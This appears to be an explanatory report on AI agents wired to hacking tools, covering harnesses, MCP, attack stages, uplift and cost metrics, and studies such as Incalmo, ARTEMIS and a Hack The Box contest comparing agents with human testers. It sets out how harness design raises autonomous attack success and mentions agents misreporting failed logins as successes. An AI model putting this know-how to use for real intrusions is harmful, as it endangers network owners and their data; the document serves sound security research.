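# AI systems connected to attack tools: how automated cyberattacks work and whether they outperform manual ones

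## How AI is connected to attack tools, and what counts as uplift

An AI-driven cyberattack is an attempt to break into computer systems in which an AI model chooses some or all of the steps. These models are large language models, programs that take in text and produce more text. A language model cannot scan a network or log in to a server on its own, but it can do both when connected to ordinary software that runs the programs specified in its output and returns the results. Security testers and criminals both now use AI this way. How much the AI adds is harder to establish than whether it can carry out an attack, because people broke into networks for decades without it, and simple self-spreading programs did so faster than any person could.

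### From text to action

A tool call links a model's text to action. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide from the US company that develops the Claude models, describes it as a contract. A programmer gives the model a list of operations and the format for requesting each one. The model can then reply with either prose or a structured request that names an operation and its inputs. According to the guide, "The model never runs anything on its own." Outside code reads the request, performs the operation and adds the result to the conversation, where the model can use it in its next reply.

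Suppose an administrator wants to know which of their company's 200 servers lack security updates. The administrator gives the model three tools: one lists the servers, one reports the software versions on a given server, and one looks up a vendor's newest version. The model requests the list, and the code returns 200 names. The model then requests the versions on the first server, compares them with the vendor's, and goes on to the second. If server 41 does not respond, a fixed script would probably log an error and move on. The model may instead check the list again, find that the server has a new name, and retry under that name. After the last server, the model lists the outdated ones and requests no further tools, which ends the cycle.

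That cycle is the agent loop, and a model working through it toward a goal is an agent. The same loop can be used for defence or attack, depending on the goal and the tools. Some tools are narrow, like the three above, and others are very broad. Anthropic trains its models on the exact format of a few common ones, including a tool that runs commands on a computer and another that operates a browser, and reports that the models use these more reliably than custom equivalents. A model with a command line can use almost any program installed on that machine, including a scanner written for human users twenty years ago, so attack tools need little adapting for AI.

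Anthropic's *Building effective agents* reserves the word "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process, and uses "workflow" for those in which a programmer has fixed the path in advance. Many AI-assisted attacks fall between the two, with a person or a script setting the order of the stages and a model working out how to complete each one.

The same guide warns that errors can compound as an agent runs. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and can never repair a mistake, completes a 100-step task only about 37 percent of the time (0.99^100). If it notices and repairs half of its mistakes, the figure rises to 61 percent. Recovering from mistakes therefore matters about as much as raw skill, and for a while agents lacked this ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the research by an international group of experts, found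 that, among other failures, agents in long attack sequences lost track of what they had already done and could not get past simple errors without a person's help. The report came out in February 2026 and described the previous year's models.

### The harness, and what an experiment actually tests

The harness is the software that runs the loop. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* distinguishes it from the sandbox, the enclosed environment where the model's code runs, and from the session, a log of everything that has happened. Most harnesses also supply standing instructions, cap the number of steps and manage memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and a long job produces far more than that, so the harness has to summarise, store or discard the excess. If it discards something without storing it, the model loses that information, and on the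 200-server job it might check a machine twice or not at all.

An experiment therefore measures a model together with its harness, which can limit what the model achieves. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks too early as it approached its context limit, so they built a workaround into the harness. When they used the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the problem was gone, and the workaround had become what Anthropic calls "dead weight". Small details of the tools matter too. Anthropic reports that, while preparing an agent for a test of programming skill, its engineers spent more time on the tools than on the instructions. They fixed a recurrent mistake with file locations by making the tool accept only complete paths. In cybersecurity, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outside groups have reportedly used better scaffolding, another word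 for the harness, to draw more capability from some models than their developers had measured before release. Because a poor result may be due to the harness, it gives only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could do.

Someone still has to connect each tool to each harness, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, reduces that work. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explains that every new data source previously needed its own custom connection. Now the owner of a tool or database can put a small program called an MCP server in front of it, and any AI application that follows the standard can use it. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), ChatGPT users' tool calls over MCP had reached 98 times their January level by August 2026. The foundation's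 examples are tasks such as preparing for a meeting and deploying software. Attackers also use MCP; according to MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that catalogues attackers' methods, the operators of a 2025 espionage campaign used it to link a coding agent to ordinary scanners and password crackers. MCP adds no attacking skill but removes some tedious programming, so it should count as a saving of labour.

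One model can also direct several others. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that splits a question into parts and starts subagents, each with its own context window, which work at the same time and send back condensed findings. On the company's internal test of research questions in 2025, such a team did 90.2 percent better than a single agent, and running subagents and tools in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90 percent. Teams used about 15 times as many tokens (the fragments of words by which providers bill) as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about four times as many. Anthropic found that teams work well on tasks that divide into independent parts but poorly on tasks whose parts depend on one another.

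In an attack, checking a thousand machines for a known flaw can be divided perfectly among agents, like the check for missing updates. Working deeper into one network can hardly be divided at all, because each step depends on what the last one found. Agent teams would probably help much more with checking the machines.

### The stages of an attack

Security specialists break attacks into stages, which together form the attack chain. The most widely used list is ATT&CK, which MITRE maintains. The current version, released on October 13, 2026 according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), has 15 stages for attacks on organisations' networks. In plain words:

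| Stage | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | The attacker gathers information about the target. |
| Resource development | The attacker obtains what the operation needs, such as servers, accounts and tools. |
| Initial access | The attacker gets into the target's network. |
| Execution | The attacker runs malicious code there. |
| Persistence | The attacker makes sure of keeping the foothold. |
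| Privilege escalation | The attacker gains higher-level permissions. |
| Stealth | The attacker makes the activity look like normal behaviour. |
| Defense impairment | The attacker breaks security tools so that defenders cannot see or trust what is happening. |
| Credential access | The attacker steals account names and passwords. |
| Discovery | The attacker works out what the network contains. |
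| Lateral movement | The attacker spreads from one machine to others. |
| Collection | The attacker gathers the data that the operation is after. |
| Command and control | The attacker communicates with the compromised machines to direct them. |
| Exfiltration | The attacker takes the data out. |
| Impact | The attacker alters, disrupts or destroys systems and data. |

Few attacks pass through all 15, and the order varies. The list is useful here mainly for checking broad claims. "AI can hack" might mean that a model did well at one stage in isolation, or that an agent went from reconnaissance to exfiltration without help. The second claim is far stronger because errors compound from one stage to the next.

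### Compared with what?

Automated attacks are much older than AI. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, crippled thousands of computers on the early internet. In 2003 the Slammer worm reached most of the world's vulnerable machines in about ten minutes. Scanners that test whole ranges of addresses for known weaknesses have been free to download for decades, and criminals routinely run scripts that try stolen passwords on one site after another. All of these tools follow fixed instructions, so they are fast and cost little to run, but they stop at the first thing their author did not foresee. An AI agent may be able to continue past that point.

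An AI-driven attack can be compared with manual work by an expert, manual work by a novice, or conventional automation, and the choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. An agent that checks 10,000 machines overnight for a well-known flaw is far faster than an expert typing commands, but a free scanner could do the same job. An agent that gets through half of a difficult network disappoints an expert but greatly extends what a novice can do. Human testers routinely use scanners, scripts and search engines, so a fair comparison with manual work lets them use these tools.

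Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define harmful capability uplift as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. One AI developer's cyber threshold similarly refers to "material uplift" beyond publicly available research or tools, enough for a person with roughly undergraduate knowledge of offensive operations to find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades such policies, objects that the developer never specifies how much uplift is material. This is a good objection, because without a number two people can look at the same result and disagree about whether it meets the threshold.

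*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that researchers mostly use "uplift" to mean a change in human performance due to AI access. It does not adopt "uplift study" as a primary term because the label doesn't specify the study design, the quantity measured, or the direction of the effect. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) limits "uplift" to cases where AI assists a person and classifies attacks by AI alone under "autonomy". A wider definition works better for judging whether AI-driven attacks outperform manual ones. Here, uplift is the improvement in an attacker's results from using AI, measured against a stated baseline without it, and it includes improvements from handing the whole attack to an agent.

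Vaccaro and colleagues define uplift as a ratio, U = HAI / H, where H is what people achieve alone and HAI is what they achieve with AI. They also ask experimenters to test the AI by itself, because U doesn't show whether the people added anything to the AI's work. In a hypothetical experiment, novices solve 10 percent of tasks alone and 40 percent with AI, and the AI alone also solves 40 percent. U is 4, but the novices only relayed the model's output. A second ratio, S, divides HAI by the better of the two solo results. Here S is 1, which means the combination did no better than the AI alone.

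When people working without AI score zero, U becomes infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign of a wholly new capability. That seems right in principle, but it is unreliable with small samples. If ten novices try a task and all fail, the true success rate for novices could still be as high as 26 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

### Six ways to be better

A single ratio also hides what has improved. At least six things can:

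- Speed is the time an attack takes, or the time between the announcement of a flaw and the first working exploit for it.
- Scale is the number of targets an attacker can work on at once.
- Cost is the money and labour that an attack consumes.
- Skill required is how much the person in charge has to know.
- Ability to find new flaws covers zero-days, the weaknesses that a vendor does not yet know about and has not patched.
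- Stealth is the ability to go unnoticed.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) sorts the gains into three broader groups: a higher chance that an attack succeeds (efficacy), more attacks (volume), and the ability to reach larger or better defended victims (target).

Doing better on one of these dimensions can mean doing worse on another. An agent that tries hundreds of things a minute is fast, but it also fills the target's logs with failed attempts, which a patient human intruder would avoid. The evidence is also uneven across the dimensions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded in February that AI had so far mainly accelerated or scaled existing methods of attack. It also had strong evidence on the discovery of flaws. In the final of a contest that DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran for automated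 security systems, one AI system found 77 percent of the weaknesses that the organisers had planted in real software, and some that nobody had planted. The systems in the contest had conventional security tools to work with, so the results are partly due to those tools.

### Cost per success

Speed, scale and cost can be combined in one measure, the expected cost of a successful attack. Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds and c the cost of one attempt. If attempts are independent, an attacker needs 1/p of them on average to succeed once, so the expected cost of a success is c/p. When p is zero, this cost is infinite because no number of attempts will succeed. Erol, El and colleagues (2025) developed the measure for language models in general in *Cost-of-Pass*. They used mathematics and knowledge questions, not hacking tasks, and compared the models' costs with the price of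 hiring a human expert.

The figures below are invented. They set an agent beside the three baselines, first against ordinary company networks and then against well-defended ones.

| Attacker | Cost per attempt (c) | p, ordinary network | c/p, ordinary network | p, well-defended network | c/p, well-defended network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional script | $0.50 | 0.001 | $500 | 0 | infinite |
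| Novice by hand | $1,000 | 0.02 | $50,000 | 0 | infinite |
| AI agent | $100 | 0.05 | $2,000 | 0.001 | $100,000 |
| Expert by hand | $8,000 | 0.8 | $10,000 | 0.4 | $20,000 |

On ordinary networks, the agent succeeds in 5 percent of attempts (p) and the expert in 80 percent. But the agent costs less per success, averaging $2,000 compared with the expert's $10,000. Twenty attempts by the agent cost $2,000 and have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one success. The old-fashioned script costs even less per success than the agent. Against well-defended networks the order changes, and the expert is cheaper per success than the agent by a factor of five. Whether AI "beats" or "trails" human attackers can therefore depend on whether the comparison uses success rate or cost per success.

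One weakness of the formula is that it assumes attempts are independent. A 5 percent success rate might mean that the attack works on every target about once in twenty tries, or that it always works on one target in twenty and never on the rest. In the second case, repeating the attack on a chosen victim is useless, and the attacker has to move on to others. This is workable for a criminal who will take money from anybody, but not for a spy who needs access to one particular ministry. The spy needs to know p for that ministry, not the average across targets.

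Failure can also be expensive, because a failed attempt may alert the defenders or lead them to the attacker. If each attempt has a chance q of exposure, and exposure costs the attacker D, the cost per success becomes (c + qD)/p. In the earlier example of ordinary networks, if D is $1,000 and the clumsy agent is exposed in half its attempts and the expert in one in twenty, the agent's cost per success rises from $2,000 to $12,000. The expert's rises only slightly, to about $10,060, so the difference in stealth is enough to remove the agent's advantage. The value of c should also include the wages of whoever supervises the agent and a share of the cost of building the harness, which published figures for model usage can leave out.

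### Where the evidence comes from

Real values for p, c and the other quantities in the comparison come from three kinds of source, of which controlled tests are the cleanest. In a human uplift study, experimenters give one group access to a model and compare its results with those of a group without access. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports work of this kind done for the research institute RAND. Other tests run an agent on its own in a cyber range, a simulated network such as The Last Ones or Cooling Tower, or on capture-the-flag puzzles, in which players break into prepared programs to retrieve a hidden string. A model's score on such puzzles measures uplift only when people without AI have attempted the same ones.

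Controlled tests may not predict results in real attacks, because experimenters cannot ethically ask volunteers to attack a real hospital and must choose a safe task instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an AI system that placed in the top 3 percent in a 2025 contest for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional one. Results from tests in which the model can read a program's source code also do not transfer reliably to targets whose code the attacker cannot see. A test can overstate a model's ability if the test questions appeared in its training data, or understate it if the testers used a weak harness. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that human studies can take months while new models arrive from week to week, so the model under test may be out of date by publication.

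Incident reports describe real attackers, targets and damage, but they don't compare attacks made with and without AI. A report that AI performed most of the steps in an intrusion doesn't show whether the same people would have managed it more slowly without AI. The reports are also a skewed sample, because investigators can describe only the attacks that somebody noticed, which will tend to be the clumsier ones. AI developers can see what happens on their own services, but not what attackers do with open-weight models on their own machines. Even a rise in the number of attacks proves little, since, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, better detection would produce the same rise.

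Researchers use threat models to try to fill the gap by calculation. They set out who might attack, how, and what limits them, then estimate how AI changes each limit. Murray and colleagues, for instance, multiply four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. They do this once for a world with negligible use of AI and again for a world where AI is used. Of the three kinds of evidence, only threat models estimate harm, which is what policymakers care about. But many of the inputs are judgements. For one scenario, nine security experts estimated AI's effect, and they differed most about quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers. For other scenarios, the researchers used language models in place of experts. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for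 decisions at this stage.

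## Experiments that changed the software between model and network

To separate the model's contribution from that of the harness (the software that connects the model to the network), researchers can keep the model, change the harness, and rerun the same attacks. A team from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic did this in 2025 with a program called Incalmo.

### Incalmo

Incalmo sits between the model and the network and translates the model's broad instructions into specific commands. The first version of the experiment tested six models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. One imitated the network of Equifax, the US credit bureau breached in 2017. Anthropic reports that models using Incalmo fully compromised five of the ten networks and partly compromised four more. Without Incalmo, no model completed an attack on any network, and the best result was a single file that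 Claude Sonnet 3.5 stole from one of them.

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) later extended the experiment to 40 networks of 22 to 50 machines. The goal was to steal data in ten of them and to gain full control of key machines in the other 30. Both conditions used Claude Sonnet 4, with five attempts per network and up to 75 minutes for each. The baseline gave the model a command line on the attacking computer and instructions that a specialist at an AI developer had helped to write. This setup had done best among the existing systems in an earlier round on ten of the networks, so it is a much fairer comparison than a model with no help.

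| Result, out of 40 networks | With Incalmo | With a command line |
|---|---|---|
| At least one key asset taken in at least one of five attempts | 37 | 3 |
| At least one key asset taken in all five attempts | 28 | 0 |
| At least half of the key assets taken, over all attempts | 21 | 0 |
| Every key asset taken, over all attempts | 9 | 0 |

The commonly quoted figure of 37 rests on a lenient definition of success, in which one stolen asset in any of the five attempts is enough. The gap is still large on every measure. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model time, not counting the labour of writing Incalmo's roughly 8,000 lines of code.

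Irrelevant and incorrect commands help to explain why the models did so badly with a command line. Depending on the model and the network, 47 to 90 percent of the commands in the logs had nothing to do with any route to the goal. When a model attempted something relevant, it got the commands wrong 6 to 41 percent of the time. One run of 108 commands also left the model with 54,000 tokens of text, including a list of file paths more than 30,000 characters long. An older tool, in which a person types the commands a model recommends, often tried to delete traces of its activity from the attacker's own computer.

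When Singer and colleagues varied the model and removed parts of Incalmo in tests on ten of the networks, the software mattered more than the choice of model. With the full program, each of ten models, some of them small and cheap, succeeded on six to nine networks. (OpenAI's strongest models were missing because the company's cyber safeguards blocked the attacks.) When the researchers took away the broad instructions and had the models choose from a list of small predefined actions, every model failed on every network.

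Most of this software was not AI. Conventional programs that experts had written in advance carried out each instruction. When the researchers gave all of that work to Claude Sonnet 3.5, the attacks failed on all three networks they tried. Ordinary automation therefore explains much of the success on the 37 networks, which matters for the question of uplift.

Singer and colleagues also ran Caldera, a free tool from MITRE that simulates attacks without a language model and has a library of more than 1,000 actions. It made little progress and frequently attacked the computer it was running on. This suggests that ordinary automation could not have done the whole job and that the model's planning helped. It doesn't prove this, because Caldera used its own actions instead of Incalmo's, and a simple fixed plan might have done better with Incalmo's actions.

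The results may also overstate Incalmo's effectiveness. The networks had no defenders, the attacks relied only on known flaws, and Anthropic notes that some of the tools were built with these scenarios in mind. The baselines did not include human testers, so the experiment measures what the software adds to a model, but not how a model with or without it would compare with a skilled person.

### The same simulation with standard tools

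In January 2026, *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities*, by the security writer Schneier (2026), quoted an Anthropic announcement that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could succeed on "a minority of the networks" without the custom toolkit. The model had only a command line on Kali Linux, a free operating system that comes with common penetration-testing tools. Schneier commented that models were improving at this faster than expected.

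The clearest case is the Equifax simulation. With the same standard tools, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had searched its own computer, concluded that the environment was too restricted, and stopped before finding the target. Sonnet 4.5 identified a 2017 flaw in the target's web software, wrote a working exploit without looking anything up, and moved through the web server to the databases behind it.

Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in two of five attempts on the Equifax simulation, and that on five of the nine networks tested it could make no meaningful progress without the toolkit. With only five attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 5 to 85 percent. It is also unclear how complete the successes were. According to the announcement, the model stole all of the simulated personal data, but a step-by-step comparison lists 48 database files for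 the older model with Incalmo and "2+" for the newer one without it.

According to Anthropic, Sonnet 3.5 could already plan an attack when something else handled the details, but lacked the technical knowledge to handle them itself. Sonnet 4.5 had that knowledge, at least for this flaw. This explanation fits the results on both models, but the flaw is one of the most heavily documented of the past decade, and a model that can exploit it from memory may fail on an obscure one. Singer and colleagues similarly worry that their own test networks, which are public, may end up in the training data of later models.

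A better model replaced the special software on some networks but not others. Whether better models will replace it on the rest depends on how much of its value comes from knowledge that models can learn.

### Whether better models still need special harnesses

In *Cochise*, Happe and Cito (2026) ask whether harnesses made for hacking are needed only temporarily. Their own harness, also called Cochise, is deliberately small, with 630 lines of code compared with about 4,900 for the core of Incalmo. They tested it on Game of Active Directory, a practice network of vulnerable Windows servers divided into three domains, or groups of machines and accounts under common administration. The agent started from a computer already inside the network. Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each took over all three domains in three of five runs, and at least one domain in every run. Opus worked faster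 but cost an average of $0.74 per compromised account, compared with $0.11 for Gemini.

Happe and Cito expect the necessary software to keep shrinking as models improve, but they don't think models can do without it yet. In pilot runs, an even simpler harness meant for programming got no further than the first break-in. They also cite earlier evidence that smaller models still benefit from more support.

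*Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026), a second study of the same practice network, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that the critical missing component is harness architecture and not model capability. Inside a large specialised harness, models covered 96 to 100 percent of 14 categories of attack technique, while the same models used directly covered only 21 to 54 percent.

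The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Using a model directly is a weaker baseline than using it with even a small, well-designed harness like Cochise, so the first few hundred lines of software may account for most of the gap. The specialised harness also let several models vote on each finding, so the comparison did not hold the model strictly fixed. The studies also measure different things. Coverage of techniques is the right measure for a penetration tester, who wants to find every weakness, but an attacker needs only one route that works.

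Adding more software can even lower performance. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 13 publicly available attack frameworks on the same DeepSeek model and 22 web-hacking puzzles, with two attempts at each. The frameworks scored between 18 and 88 out of a possible 130 points. Two general-purpose coding agents with short instructions scored 72 and 69, both higher than nine of the 13 specialised frameworks. When Peng and colleagues removed the built-in library of security knowledge from six frameworks, three improved, one from 42 points to 57, because the library had often led the agent to pursue the wrong flaw. Another test found that one framework did about as well with a reduced set of tools as with the full set.

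The best frameworks in that comparison still beat the plain coding agents. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) cites similar gains from a harness called CHECKMATE, which raised success by more than 20 percent and cut costs by more than half with the same underlying model.

How much a harness matters seems to depend on how hard the task is for the model. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) deliberately chose a mid-level model because a leading one would have solved the easier puzzles in any harness, hiding the differences between them. Most of these researchers work at Alias Robotics, a security company that also made the model. The model solved between 7 and 15 of 33 capture-the-flag puzzles, depending on which of five harnesses it used. The lowest-scoring harness had a $10 spending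 limit on each run, so part of that range may be due to the limit rather than to harness design. Four harnesses working in parallel solved 19 puzzles when they shared their findings and 17 when they didn't, a difference too small to show much about the value of sharing.

In programming tests, where there is more data, the effect of the harness also depends on the model. A survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), finds that OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, solved between 23.2 and 38.8 percent of software-engineering tasks depending on the harness. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was 73.2 to 77.6 percent. The comparison is rough because it pools two versions of Opus, but a drop in the spread from about 16 points to about 4 is hard to dismiss.

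Harnesses with similar success rates can differ widely in cost. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports 300 trials with three harnesses and two models on programming tasks. Pass rates differed by no more than 8 percentage points between harnesses, while the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found a smaller difference in hacking, where two harnesses solved 15 puzzles each, one at $341 per solved puzzle and the other at $114. The expected cost of a success is c/p, the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. Once the model is good enough, the harness may stop affecting p and still have a large effect on c, which could determine whether attacking thousands of targets is profitable.

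Special harnesses are therefore becoming less necessary for tasks that the leading models have nearly mastered. They still help with smaller models and harder tasks, and a poor harness wastes a lot of money even when the model succeeds.

### Attackers who adapt their agents

Most of these experiments compare finished harnesses, but a real attacker can keep changing the harness until it works. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Princeton University, tried to measure how much this helps. The team limited a hypothetical attacker to eight hours on one H100, a chip for training and running AI models, at a cost of less than $36. The attacker could not consult experts, look up solutions or use a stronger model, so every improvement had to come from the agent's own successes and failures.

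Wei and colleagues tested the agent with an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters, on 36 puzzles from a hacking contest for high-school students. The original agent solved 58 percent of them on an average single attempt. They tried five kinds of change, including more attempts, longer runs and retraining. Revising the agent's instructions after each failure helped most. Within the budget, the best changes raised the score by more than 40 percent, to above 81 percent, or roughly eight more puzzles.

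The baseline in the headline figure is the score for one attempt, but the largest gains came where the agent could try again. If every puzzle had the same 58 percent chance of success and the attempts were independent, a second attempt alone would raise the score to 82 percent (1 − 0.42²). In practice, some puzzles are much harder for the agent than others, and more attempts bring diminishing returns. Still, a good part of the gain may come from repeated attempts rather than a more capable agent.

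Wei and colleagues would reply that real attackers can also make repeated attempts, but only against some targets. Somebody who has copied a program to their own computer can attack it a thousand times, starting afresh each time, but this isn't possible with a login page that locks the account after a few wrong passwords. Against a target like the login page, the attacker must improve the agent beforehand on practice material and hope it works the first time. Those preparations need more computing power, and they produced smaller gains under the small budget.

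They argue from this that testing a model in one fixed harness understates the risk. Hacking suits trial and error unusually well because an attacker can usually tell at once whether an attempt has worked, and the possible profits justify spending far more than $36. They say testers should at least raise the number of attempts and the length of runs until the score stops rising, and show that it has stopped. They also note that a bill California's governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered some modified versions of a model along with the original.

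The argument is sound within its limits, but the size of the gain may not generalize. The model is now old, the puzzles are easy by professional standards, and the programming results suggest that stronger models depend less on the details of their harness. Those results compare existing harnesses, though, and don't cover one adjusted to a particular model.

*Reinforcement Building*, a November 2026 study of security agents for defenders, automatically built harnesses for individual models and then swapped them. Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, gained 32.2 percentage points with its own harness and 24.5 with one built for another model. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B lost 12.2 points with a harness built for another model. The tasks were defensive, but there is no obvious reason why attack agents should be different. A tester who puts every model into the same harness may therefore badly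 underrate some of them, and may even rank them in the wrong order.

Tests under equal conditions are still useful. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gave six pairs of model and harness the same prompts and step limits. Part of the test took place in eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. The best pair, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's general-purpose programming harness Codex, completed 31.7 percent of the tasks inside those networks. It completed 46.3 percent when the researchers supplied the network layout, the known flaws and some hints. The first figure is better for comparing the six pairs, but an attacker who had already scouted the network would start closer to the second and could also adapt the harness.

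## AI agents compared with human testers, and novices with and without AI

Experiments with harnesses compare AI systems with one another or with conventional software. To compare an agent with a person, researchers have to give both the same target and the same amount of time. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025), a team led from Stanford University did this on the live network of a large research university, testing ten security professionals, several existing agents and its own new agent, ARTEMIS.

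### ARTEMIS and ten professionals

The target was the university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnetworks. Seven subnetworks were open to the internet, and participants could reach the other five only through the university's private connection. The university checked for known flaws every month and had strict rules on patching. Each professional received $2,000 for about ten hours of work, along with a student-level account and a computer with the usual penetration-testing tools. The agents used the same kind of computer.

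ARTEMIS consists of a supervisor model, sub-agents that receive instructions written for each task, and a module that checks findings before submitting them. Between sessions, it summarises its progress and clears its context, so it can run for much longer than most agents. At its peak, it ran eight sub-agents at once. Lin and colleagues tested two versions, one with GPT-5 throughout and one with a mixture of supervisor models and Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

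Each valid finding earned points for severity, from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical flaw. It also earned points for technical complexity, which combined the difficulty of detecting the flaw (DC) with the difficulty of exploiting it (EC). Participants who exploited a flaw received DC + EC, while those who only confirmed that it existed received DC − 0.2 × EC. For example, a critical flaw with a DC of 4 and an EC of 5 would be worth 17 points if exploited and 11 if only confirmed.

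| Rank of 15 | Participant | Valid findings / all reported | Severity | Complexity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional | 13 / 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 / 11 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Professional | 8 / 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Professional | 13 / 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 / 11 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 4 / 7 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
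| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 / 7 | 13 | 10.6 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 / 5 | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten professionals, and 82 percent of its reports were valid. Eight of the professionals submitted no false reports. The harness again made a large difference. GPT-5 outscored five professionals when run in ARTEMIS, two in Codex and none in CyAgent, an agent from earlier academic research. Codex stopped in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in under two hours. Three other agents found nothing. Claude Code and a system called MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo, which had done well on simulated networks, stalled during reconnaissance.

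Lin and colleagues contrast the $60 an hour that a professional costs with $18 for some versions of ARTEMIS, including the one that came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost exactly what the average US penetration tester earns. Ten hours' cost divided by the number of valid findings is about $30 for the cheaper version and $66 for the better one. At $60 an hour, the average professional in the study cost $87 per finding, and the two who each found 13 flaws cost $46. These figures leave out an employer's overheads and the researcher who watched each agent session. A full-time supervisor on $60 an hour would raise the cheaper version's cost to $78 an hour, though a criminal might well do without one.

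The human testers did better than ARTEMIS where the work involved a graphical screen. Eight of the ten testers found a way to take control of Windows machines through a remote-control tool that runs in a browser. ARTEMIS works through text commands and had trouble with the tool's interface, so it reported some minor weaknesses there and moved on. It also reported failed logins as successful, because the server returned the code for a successful request while sending the visitor back to the login page. A person looking at the screen would have noticed this at once. The best professionals were also more likely to use one flaw to get deeper into the network, whereas ARTEMIS tended to report a flaw immediately and look for another.

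Working through text instead of a browser sometimes helped ARTEMIS. Six professionals found a flaw in the management page of one server, but none found the same flaw in an older server, because their browsers refused to open its outdated encrypted connection. Both versions of ARTEMIS were able to connect. ARTEMIS was also better at following up leads, because it immediately started a sub-agent on each promising one. One of the top professionals noted a vulnerable server but never went back to it.

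Lin and colleagues investigated why ARTEMIS had missed some flaws by giving the GPT-5 version hints about four that people had found. It found each of them with at least one level of hint, and they conclude that it has more trouble recognising where a flaw might be than exploiting it. The evidence for this is thin, because the agent had only one attempt at each level, and it found one of the flaws with the strongest hint and with a weak one but missed it with a medium one.

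### How far the ranking can be trusted

The mixed version of ARTEMIS finished second, 5.2 points ahead of the next professional. That margin is smaller than the 8 points a critical flaw earns for severity alone. Each version ran only once, so another run might have scored quite differently. The professional who won had also done a good deal of reconnaissance before receiving the computer that the others started with, which makes the winner's lead hard to interpret.

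The choice of scoring formula matters less, because ARTEMIS would still have ranked second on severity alone and third on either complexity or the number of valid findings. However, the formula doesn't penalize false reports, which take a client time to check and could lead an attacker to waste effort.

Ten professionals are too few for a firm conclusion about the profession. If one of the ten beats an agent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of similar professionals who would beat it runs from less than 1 percent to about 45 percent. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small for meaningful significance tests. They also recruited the participants through referrals and professional communities, so the ten may not have been typical.

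The time limit could have favoured either side. A normal penetration test lasts one to two weeks, but the professionals had ten hours of active work within four days of access. They submitted findings throughout, and the best of them might have got much further into the network with another week. An agent that doesn't tire might also have gained from a longer test.

The biggest difference from a real attack was that the test was authorized. Everyone began with a valid account, and the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. Nobody had a reason to avoid detection, so the study provides no evidence on stealth. The rules also prohibited deceiving staff or students, although deception is one of the most common ways into a real network.

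ARTEMIS therefore compares well with professionals at finding flaws in a large network when nobody tries to stop it. Finding such flaws is a substantial part of a penetration tester's job. The models date from 2025, and stronger ones would probably do better, but in the same test they would still have the advantage of working unopposed.

### The same puzzles for people and AI

Contests provide many more human participants. In November 2025 Hack The Box, a company that runs online security training, held a 72-hour contest called NeuroGrid with 36 puzzles. According to Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, 958 human-only teams and 120 AI teams tried at least one puzzle. In the AI teams, people oversaw agents that connected through MCP. The best human team solved all 36 puzzles, and the best AI team solved 32. Three puzzles were not solved by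 any AI team.

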